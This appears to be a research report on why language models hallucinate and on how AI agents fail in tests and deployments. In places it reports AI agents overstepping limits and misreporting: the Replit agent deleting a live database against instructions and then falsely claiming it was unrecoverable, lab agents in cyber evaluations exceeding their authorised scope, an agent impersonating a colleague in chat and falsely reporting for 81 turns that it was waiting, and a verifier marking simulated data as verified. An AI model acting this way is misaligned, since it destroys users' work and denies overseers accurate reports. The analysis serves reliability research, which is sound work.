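### Why pretraining produces false statements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text during pretraining. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument for each stage.

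For pretraining, they compare writing a valid statement with the seemingly easier task of recognising one. In this second task, half of the test statements are valid ones from the same distribution as the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting. A program computes the probability that the model would write a given statement and labels the statement valid if this exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the two tasks:

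err ≥ 2 × err(classification) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err(classification) is the share of test statements it would sort wrongly, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total probability that the distribution of its training text gives them.

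Suppose a woman's birthday is missing from the training text, and the model gives each of 365 days the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is slightly below the threshold, so the program labels them all invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the classification error is 1/2. No date's probability exceeds the threshold, so *δ* is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model names a wrong date in 364 of 365 cases, which is also 99.7%.

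A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem accounts for this with *δ*, which would be large because the model would use the phrase far more often than it appears in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, since adjusting the probabilities to reduce it would improve the model's predictions. The result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained. Post-training can increase *δ*, and Kalai and colleagues expect a model that no longer hallucinates to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

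Models are more likely to hallucinate arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, than things that follow learnable patterns, such as spelling. After pretraining, the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. If many people's birthdays appear only once, each in a single obituary, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those facts appear many times.

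References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, because models often invent them even though real ones usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain letter-counting errors similarly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a person's birthday if it was never recorded.

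### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing factual errors.

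On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

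*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so the model should give it. With a 60% chance, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

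To see whether such scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. When the question included the rule that abstaining earned half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for mistakes, the method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also improved the other three models' scores.

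Much of this benefit came from the penalty itself. The method also raised all four models' scores when wrong answers lost a point but the penalty wasn't stated in the question. Stating the rule mainly helped the models without the method, for example raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, their scores without the method were negative, so they would have done better by never answering.

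### Objections to the incentive argument

Language models can decline to answer a question, since "I don't know" is also a sequence of words. GPT-5-mini gave such responses to most of the SimpleQA questions. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is therefore wrong to argue that models have no mechanism for withholding an answer because they must always produce a next word. The paper uses this argument to reject the idea that models guess because tests reward it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than the difficulty of the question did, although this does not show how accurate that confidence is.

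Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both claims can be true if abstentions don't count as hallucinations, because a model that can't answer everything correctly could still, in principle, avoid asserting falsehoods.

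The commercial objection is more serious. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that a 75% threshold would spoil the product for users, who want a confident answer to any question, and that checking for uncertainty takes more computing power. Both points apply more to a casual chatbot than to the refund agent, whose mistakes cost money. The threshold can also vary with the task, and at *t* = 0 the instruction is to make the best guess. However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real requests.

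It is also unclear how much of the problem the incentives explain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that often abstains, even though abstaining lowers its accuracy on a well-known test.

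Training a model to follow the rule has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that put a target in the prompt and used the same penalties as rewards in training. The model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the target. With one exception, the four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough to make answering worthwhile at the higher penalties.

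### Current rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstentions, so it works much like Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The test is also part of the company's Intelligence Index, so at least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing.

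In the latest edition, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) checks whether a model's response matches the description of a person, place or other entity. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Such recommendations are dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under an invented name. For summaries, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates for selected models from 2024 and 2025, as judged by a language model given human-annotated examples.

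| Test | Task and grading | Treatment of abstention | Hallucination or error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, as run by Kalai and colleagues | Short factual questions; GPT-4.1 grades | Separate category | 20.8% (GPT-5-mini), 76.8% (o4-mini) |
| *KGHaluBench* | Knowledge of entities; an automatic filter compares answers with descriptions | Separate category | 30.00% (Llama-3.1-8B), 58.67% (Gemma-2-9B) |
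| *PhantomBench* | Questions about things that don't exist | The desired response | 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73.3% (Gemma 3) |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Package recommendations; a package that doesn't exist is an error | Refusals lower the rate per response | 3.63% to 5.02% of packages mentioned |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | Summaries of a source; a language model judges | Not a separate category in the published rates | 6.26% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) to 20.74% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

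This table does not show that models are safer at recommending packages than at summarising, because the tasks differ in difficulty and some tests select questions that models tend to get wrong. Results also depend on the topic. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when the questions concerned well-established science. The graders also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by a team at the search company Vectara, says that both specialised detectors and LLM judges still have difficulty identifying hallucinations in summaries.

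Even on one test, the rate depends on the denominator. The SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models can produce three different "hallucination rates":

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Questions attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |

*AA-Omniscience* uses the second definition for its hallucination rate, which rewards declining to answer. In an edition from about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the best rate, 1%. Under that definition, it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right, and a user who wanted information would learn little from it.

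The choice of denominator can reverse a model's ranking. In the package study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five models per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests. A team comparing models should therefore look at the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers together, on the same test.

### What has improved and what search changes

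Factual recall has clearly improved. When *AA-Omniscience* appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis listed a best score of 33 by about April 2026, and the best score is now 54. Changes to the test may explain part of this rise, since Fable 5.1 scored 43 in the edition from about September and 46 in the latest, but a three-point difference is much too small to explain the whole gain.

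Even the strongest models still guess. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 gets about 22% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 10%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one roughly 70% of the time, so its high score comes mostly from answering more questions correctly.

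Models also still invent software packages. The best of the five models tested in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a 2024 study. The improvement has come from the worst models, which have caught up with the best. Neither test measures omissions or sycophancy, so these results don't show whether those failures have become rarer.

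Search can supply a fact that the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but note that tests graded only as right or wrong still reward guessing when it finds nothing. Search also doesn't help with miscalculations. *HalluHard*, a test of multi-turn conversations, remains difficult for leading models even with web search. On tasks that require citations, models make more mistakes in later turns because they build on earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references reappear.

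Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, also changes which failures a developer has to look for. When the prompt contains the right document, missing knowledge is less of a concern, and developers need to pay more attention to whether the model reads the document correctly. For the shop, retrieving the current policy would often prevent the model from making up a return period. It would not have prevented the 120-euro refund, because the agent misread the correct order record it already had.

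## Which failures recur across agents and deployments

The same mistake can have different names in different taxonomies, so the clearest evidence of recurring failures comes from runs labelled under a single scheme. Barke and colleagues applied AgentRx's nine categories to four sets of failed runs. Each run counts once, under its critical failure.

| Critical failure | Retail helpdesk (39 runs) | Cloud services (42) | Web and file tasks (44) | Earlier datasets (45) |
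|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Instructions or plan not followed | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Under-specified request | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Plan for the wrong goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Blocked by a guardrail or access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| System failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
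| No tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

### What recurs and what comes with the task

Misread tool output and failure to follow instructions or a plan are common in all four sets. Together they account for 93 of the 170 runs. They probably recur across the sets because the agents, despite having very different jobs, all had to follow instructions and read tool results.

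Both categories are also broad. Skipping a required approval and making an unplanned payment both count as adherence failures, although a developer would prevent them in different ways. A broad category is more likely to appear in every column than a narrow one such as malformed calls.

Other failures depend on the task. Under-specified requests caused a third of the retail failures but none of the failures on web and file tasks. In the retail test, a language model plays the customer and reveals details during the conversation, so the agent has to ask for what it needs. The web tasks are mostly self-contained questions, and the agent has nobody to ask. In the cloud runs, agents never planned for the wrong goal, perhaps because they follow a troubleshooting guide that supplies the plan.

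Blocked access decided the outcome of a fifth of the web and file runs and almost none of the others. Websites go offline or block automated visitors, whereas the simulated shop's tools are always available. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two sets of retrieval tasks first on the live web and then on saved copies of the relevant pages. Scores rose in all four comparisons, in one case from 30.6% to 68.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The saved pages were also cleaner and easier to search, so better access explains only part of the gain.

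The refund agent most resembles the retail helpdesk. Its team should expect it to misread records and break policy rules, as with any agent, and should also look for cases where the customer has left something out. Blocked websites would matter only if the agent also had to book a courier online.

### Reading the percentages

With about 40 runs in each set, the percentages are rough. Eight of the 39 retail failures came from misread output, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 11% to 36%, so the table can't show that misreading is rarer in retail than on the web. Under-specified requests accounted for 13 of the 39 retail failures and none of the 44 web failures, a difference much too large to be chance.

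The percentages also describe failed runs only. In the retail test, the agent attempted 115 tasks and failed 39. Misread output therefore decided the outcome of 7% of all attempts, and missing information decided 11%. The other sets contain only failed runs, so the same conversion isn't possible.

Labelling only the critical failure in a run hides how many other mistakes it contains. The annotators marked 295 errors in the 44 web and file runs, or almost seven per run, but only 52 in the retail runs and 55 in the cloud runs, or little more than one per run. This omission matters most for malformed calls, because an agent that receives an error message can usually correct the call and continue. Malformed calls can therefore be common even if they account for few critical failures.

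The models that produced the runs in the table are old. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, produced both the retail runs and the web and file runs. The cloud runs come from Flash, an agent system first described in 2024. Most of the fourth set comes from MAST's collection, whose newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

### MAST's shares

A run can have several MAST labels, so the figures Cemri and colleagues publish are shares of all labels, not shares of runs.

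| Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% |
| Unawareness of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Task derailment | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Premature termination | 6.2% |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
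| Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | 1.9% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Information withholding | 0.85% |

AgentRx has no direct equivalent for MAST's two most common failure modes, and MAST has no category for misreading a tool's output. The schemes overlap most on failures to follow instructions. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8% of MAST's labels, and AgentRx's broader adherence category accounts for 18% to 33% of critical failures. Together, these figures suggest that agents often depart from their instructions. MAST also identifies two problems that AgentRx spreads across other categories. Stopping too early or failing to recognise when to stop accounts for 18.6% of MAST's labels, and poor checking accounts for 17.3%.

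The overall shares depend heavily on which systems are in the collection. ChatDev, MetaGPT and the mathematics system AG2 supplied 83% of the 1,642 traces, so the table mostly describes programming and mathematics. The total includes 200 traces from CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023.

Individual systems fail in quite different ways. AppWorld, whose agents report to a central supervisor without a fixed workflow, often stopped too early. OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent repeated steps and verified its work incorrectly. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and coordination but 1.56 times as many in verification. A developer who copied the overall shares into a worksheet could therefore be badly wrong about a particular agent.

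Another set of figures most likely comes from MAST and so doesn't independently confirm it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, gives a prevalence for each of MAST's 14 modes "across our trajectories", but the figures match those of Cemri and colleagues apart from one rounding difference. Jha and colleagues also claim that their new agent design eliminates categories responsible for more than two thirds of observed failures, a total that comes from the same figures.

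### Common failures and telling ones

A failure can be common without doing much harm. Jha and colleagues showed this by comparing failed and successful runs on ITBench, a test in which an agent reads a computer system's alerts, logs and measurements to find what caused an outage. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports further results for the same three models, based on 310 runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted a first version of that analysis in December.

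| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall (share of true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

For Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification was almost five times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Step repetition, the most common mode in MAST's data, appeared in 59% of the model's failed runs and 71% of its successful ones, so it doesn't indicate that a run will fail. Someone diagnosing an outage may have good reason to repeat a measurement, such as to see whether a service is recovering. Sebin and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes failed because it didn't repeat its checks often enough.

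Incorrect verification is a more useful sign of failure for some models than for others. Suppose 25 of 100 Gemini runs fail, roughly what its mean recall suggests. On average, incorrect verification would appear in 16.5 of those runs and in 10.5 of the 75 successful ones, so a run with this mode would have a 61% chance of having failed, compared with 25% for a run picked at random. If GPT-OSS-120B fails in 88 of 100 runs, the same calculation gives 93%, only slightly above the 88% for a run picked at random.

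Part of the association follows from how incorrect verification is defined. The label covers any check that lets a wrong answer through, so a failed run that included a check is likely to receive it. The figures are still a good reason to have something other than the model confirm the result, as Sebin and colleagues recommend. They don't show that better checking would have prevented the failures, since an agent that detects a wrong answer may still be unable to find the right one.

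Sebin and colleagues first describe incorrect verification as the most prominent fatal failure but later list it among those from which an agent can recover. The later description fits the data better, because up to half of the successful runs contained this failure. Their reported "52 percent increase" in this mode for Gemini-3-Flash matches the difference between 66% and 14%, so it is an increase of 52 percentage points. The match suggests that their analysis and the one by Jha and colleagues share at least some runs, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings.

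Failures to stop at the right time distinguished failed runs from successful ones more clearly for Kimi-K2. Premature termination and unawareness of termination conditions were 46 and 43 points more common in its failed runs, if these figures use the same measure. A mismatch between reasoning and action appeared in 92% of its failed runs. Sebin and colleagues describe runs in which the model worked out the correct next step and then issued an irrelevant command. About a quarter of its failed runs included task derailment, often because the agent had stopped working on the outage to debug its own scripts.

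Agents can also break their assigned roles and still produce the right answer. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) tuned teams of agents for one subject and tested them on others. One agent, called the Legal Text Extractor, tried to solve a physics problem. A language model labelled 100 logs using MAST and assigned 59.1% of the errors to six modes related to roles and communication. Yet how closely agents kept to their roles barely correlated with accuracy (between −0.10 and 0.11 on the six datasets). Role violations are probably much more common in this study than in MAST's own data because the researchers deliberately gave the teams unfamiliar work.

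### Agents that never look

The IT operations runs also cast some doubt on whether misreading is always the leading problem. Jha and colleagues checked whether the evidence an agent needed had ever entered its context, the text available to the model. Often it had not, because the agent had never examined the relevant part of the system or hadn't requested the right data. Agents ignored evidence that was in their context in only a few cases.

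*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) reports similar results for a more recent model. It tests an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 while the agent's tools change from one version of the environment to the next. The most common failure was leaving out a necessary tool call. Calls with invalid parameters made up less than 10% of failures. When the agent received a summary of earlier experience, more of its failures came from not discovering a newly available tool, presumably because the summary described an outdated set of tools.

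AgentRx has no separate category for an agent's failure to look up information it should have checked. An annotator might label the omission an adherence failure, an invention or an incomplete request, depending on what happened next. For example, the refund agent might pay for a lost parcel without checking the courier's tracking page. The trace would contain no misread output or error message, so a developer who looked only for those would miss the problem.

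### What changes with newer models

A failure common to agents should still appear when the model changes. The best test is to classify the failures of an older and a newer model on the same task using the same scheme, but such comparisons are still rare.

*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, with GPT-5-mini, from 2025. The models had to read a bug report and write a test that fails on the faulty program and passes once the bug is fixed. The researchers classified 435 failed attempts by hand. The most common problems were faulty implementations and mechanical failures, such as producing no test or naming a file that didn't exist. The stronger model, GPT-5-mini, had fewer failures caused by a lack of technical or problem-specific context.

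GPT-5-mini still overlooked a plain requirement in one case, ignoring the part of a bug report that called for a particular software library. This resembles the adherence failures in AgentRx. The raw failure totals for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini are hard to compare because GPT-4o-mini sometimes produced no test to evaluate. A model that completes more of the task can therefore end up with more labelled failures.

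Where an agent fails can also change when its model is upgraded. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash the same multi-step security task. The older model usually failed before obtaining the information it needed, while the newer one often obtained it but failed to finish. Guidance that helped the older model obtain the information made the newer one less likely to obtain it. A team that keeps its old instructions after an upgrade may therefore be correcting for a weakness the new model no longer has.

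In models that only answer questions, some failures also disappear while others persist. *ProbeLLM* (2026) shows this by grouping the mistakes of successive models by topic. The more advanced models' remaining weaknesses are increasingly in specialised scientific subjects. These findings concern knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether agents have become better at following a plan.

User reports have also shifted toward incorrect behaviour. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of problems with open-source models, crashes made up 59.6% of the 245 issues for the first Qwen model, and incorrect behaviour made up 20.8%. For Qwen2.5, incorrect behaviour rose to 40.1% of 247 issues. This doesn't mean that the newer model made more mistakes, because users whose software no longer crashes get far enough to notice what it does wrong, and the percentages don't account for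 how many people used each version without trouble.

### The same scheme on different models

Comparisons between current models of different strength are more common than comparisons over time. They can't replace them, but they show which failures a more capable model tends to avoid. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test for agents, assigns each failed run to one of five categories. When stronger models failed, they most often finished with a wrong result. The smallest models most often ran out of steps, which accounted for up to 43% of failures (EuroLLM-9B). Changes to things the agent should have left alone were a substantial problem for every model. In the online shop, an agent might refund the headphones correctly but also cancel the carrying case by mistake.

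Zhu and colleagues ran four models from 2025 in the same harness (the software around the model) and used a language model to label the causes of failure. "Reasoning deficit" was the largest category for Qwen3-235B (71.6%), Gemini-3-Flash (52.1%) and GPT-5-mini (49.2%). This fits the idea that stronger models fail less on form and more on substance, but the category is so broad that developers can learn little from it about what to repair.

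The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose largest category was parsing failure (37.8%), in which the harness can't interpret the model's output. Tool-calling errors accounted for another 12.9% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 also reached the step limit in 32.4% and 24.5% of their failures, respectively.

These figures seem to contradict AgentRx, where malformed calls were almost never the critical failure. The difference probably comes more from the harness and the labelling than from the models. When Zhu and colleagues replaced a test's text-based commands with structured tool calls, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The traces suggest most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures.

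The same change of harness can also lower a model's score. GPT-4o completed 76 of the 115 retail tasks (66%) in Barke and colleagues' runs. In Zhu and colleagues' harness, it scored 28.7% on the retail part of the same benchmark, partly because its longer messages delayed tool calls or didn't fit the expected format. A table of failures therefore describes a model together with its harness, and teams that use the same model in a different harness may see different failures.

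Overall, departures from instructions persist in newer models, while problems of form depend strongly on the set-up. As models improve, wrong results make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Most of the named models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the strongest models of autumn 2026. Fault diagnosis in IT systems was still difficult in spring 2026, when the leading models scored below 50% in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), published in May.

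### What teams with deployed agents report

All these runs took place in tests. To study agents in use, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main results cover 86 surveyed systems in production or pilot use. The main development challenge was reliability, which they define as consistently correct behaviour over time.

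The deployed systems probably fail differently from those in the failure datasets, partly because their runs are shorter. In the survey, 68% of the agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, whereas the typical retail run in AgentRx had 36 steps and the typical web run 33. A short run gives an agent less time to start repeating steps or forget instructions. People also directly used 92.5% of the systems, so they could often answer a question or reject a bad result. The interviews suggest that this was partly deliberate, with teams first giving agents to their own employees, where mistakes would do less harm.

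Changing the model also caused failures. Some teams had adapted their prompts and software so closely to one model that a newer one broke the workflow, and they kept the old model running alongside it. As with the shift between Gemini versions, a model with a higher average score can still fail at a step that its predecessor handled well.

The survey can't show how often each failure occurs, because a team's main challenge may be something rare but damaging. It also leaves out many of the worst cases, since the interviews covered systems that had reached a pilot or production, and a team that gave up because its agent was unreliable had little chance of being included. Companies decided whether their employees could take part, and many survey respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates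 of prevalence.

Detecting failures is also a problem. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on methods such as user comparisons or expert feedback, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Reviewers can recognise an answer that looks wrong, but they may well accept a plausible refund based on the wrong field. Such failures would be missing from both the teams' own accounts and the survey.

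### Incidents outside the test

Public incidents show what can happen when nobody intervenes in time. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Under AgentRx, the deletion would count as an adherence failure and the false statement as invented information. The false statement made the deletion worse, since a user who believed it might not have tried to recover the data.

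Lemkin's case became well known partly because he has a large audience and described it publicly as it happened. A company that loses a database in the same way has good reasons to keep quiet. The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot became public because a customer took the airline to a tribunal, which most people who receive wrong advice about a fare don't do.

Incident databases are subject to the same selection. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on news coverage and public submissions. It is useful for finding examples that a team hasn't considered, but dramatic failures are more likely to enter it than small ones, and several articles about one event can make a problem seem more common. An overpayment of 40 euros would almost certainly never appear. The number of entries could rise because there are more failures, more agents in use or more journalists looking for such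 stories, and readers can't tell which from the entries alone.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes cyber evaluations in which AI laboratories' agents acted outside their authorised scope. These evaluations have a different bias. If an agent knowingly exceeded the limits of its task, that would count as an adherence failure under AgentRx. A skipped approval in the retail helpdesk falls into the same category, but the harm differs because of what each agent could reach.

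Laboratories keep detailed logs and can investigate an incident more thoroughly than most companies, so their reports may be more accurate than a customer's account. But they had given these agents tasks that involved breaking into systems, and few businesses would assign such tasks. They also choose what to publish and can disclose only what they have noticed.

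## How errors spread through a run, and how they are caught in time

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often, because a long run gives it many chances to make one. The simplest model of this assumes that every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and that a single error ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

P = *p*ⁿ

At 95% per step, a run of 20 steps succeeds 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The model can also allow for repair. If the agent or the software around it repairs a share *r* of the errors, only the rest count:

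P = [1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If an agent repairs 60% of its errors, 2% of steps leave a lasting error instead of 5%. The success rate for a 20-step run then rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 67% (0.98²⁰), although the agent makes as many mistakes as before. To complete 90% of such runs, it would have to repair about nine in ten errors or get 99.5% of its steps right in the first place.

### Errors are neither independent nor equal

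The model treats steps as independent and equally likely to succeed, but some runs are harder than others. Suppose the refund agent gets 99% of its steps right when an order has one item and 91% when it has several, and orders are split evenly between the two. The average is still 95%. Over 20 steps, the agent completes 82% of the single-item runs and 15% of the multi-item runs. That is 48% overall, instead of the 36% expected if every step had a 95% chance of success. A shop that knows only the average accuracy per step can't work out how many runs will succeed.

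Errors also depend on earlier ones. Once the agent has mistaken 120 euros for the price of the headphones, it may do everything else correctly, from filling in the payment call to writing the reply, and still pass on the wrong figure at each step. Errors get harder to fix with time. Before the payment, the agent only has to reread the order, but afterwards the shop has to ask the customer for 40 euros back.

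The assumption that all errors are equally serious is just as doubtful. The repaired 60% could be mostly malformed tool calls, which produce an error message, while the misread prices go unnoticed. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 500 failed runs from four agent tests. In 23 runs, the agent being reviewed repeatedly misused a tool, and it got past the problem in 16 of them. In 119 runs, it repeatedly tried and failed to fix something, and it recovered in only 11. The compounding model explains why long runs are fragile, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting a success rate.

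### How faults move between layers

Faults also spread from one part of a system to another. Lin and Zhang describe this using the 11 layers of their failure stack. A fault can move up the stack, as when a memory error in the hardware corrupts a model's weights and the model then misclassifies its inputs. It can also move down, as when an agent's poor reasoning strains the infrastructure beneath it. In the shop, an agent that keeps repeating the same order lookup could slow the database for everyone.

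In a feedback loop, the effects of a fault come back and make it worse. Lin and Zhang list such loops among the failures of systems that keep learning while in use, but a loop doesn't require learning. If the slow database makes lookups time out and the agent retries them, the load on the database keeps growing. Lin and Zhang's cases are only illustrations, so they don't show how often faults spread in these ways.

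### Where errors enter long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a study of failed runs. Its first example is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The misdirected message would have been easy to correct on its own, but the agent kept believing that Alex had received the question.

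To study such chains, Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to read the full traces of 96 runs, most from the Who&When dataset and eight from MAST's. One run had a correct answer, leaving 95 failures. For each failure, Claude recorded where the error began, how it spread and what might have stopped it. No people labelled the same runs with this scheme, so the results are one model's reading. The main outside check is Who&When's human label for the decisive step in each run. The step where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of that label in 59% of 88 runs and came after it in 11 runs.

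Errors in the Who&When runs usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of all the failures, the agent had made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it had invented something. Misread or overlooked results accounted for 11%. AgentRx's annotators blamed misread output much more often, but they labelled different runs and used different categories. In Who&When, misreadings took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for inventions.

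In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 runs the agents never mentioned this evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically made a new plan based on the same false belief.

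Wang and colleagues emphasise that evidence of the error is usually available but goes unread. Their sample can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because it contains only failures. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and corrected itself, its run would probably have succeeded and never entered the sample. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that no response removed the error. The data do show that a monitor could have stopped many of these failures using information already in the trace.

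### From a list of failure modes to a set of checks

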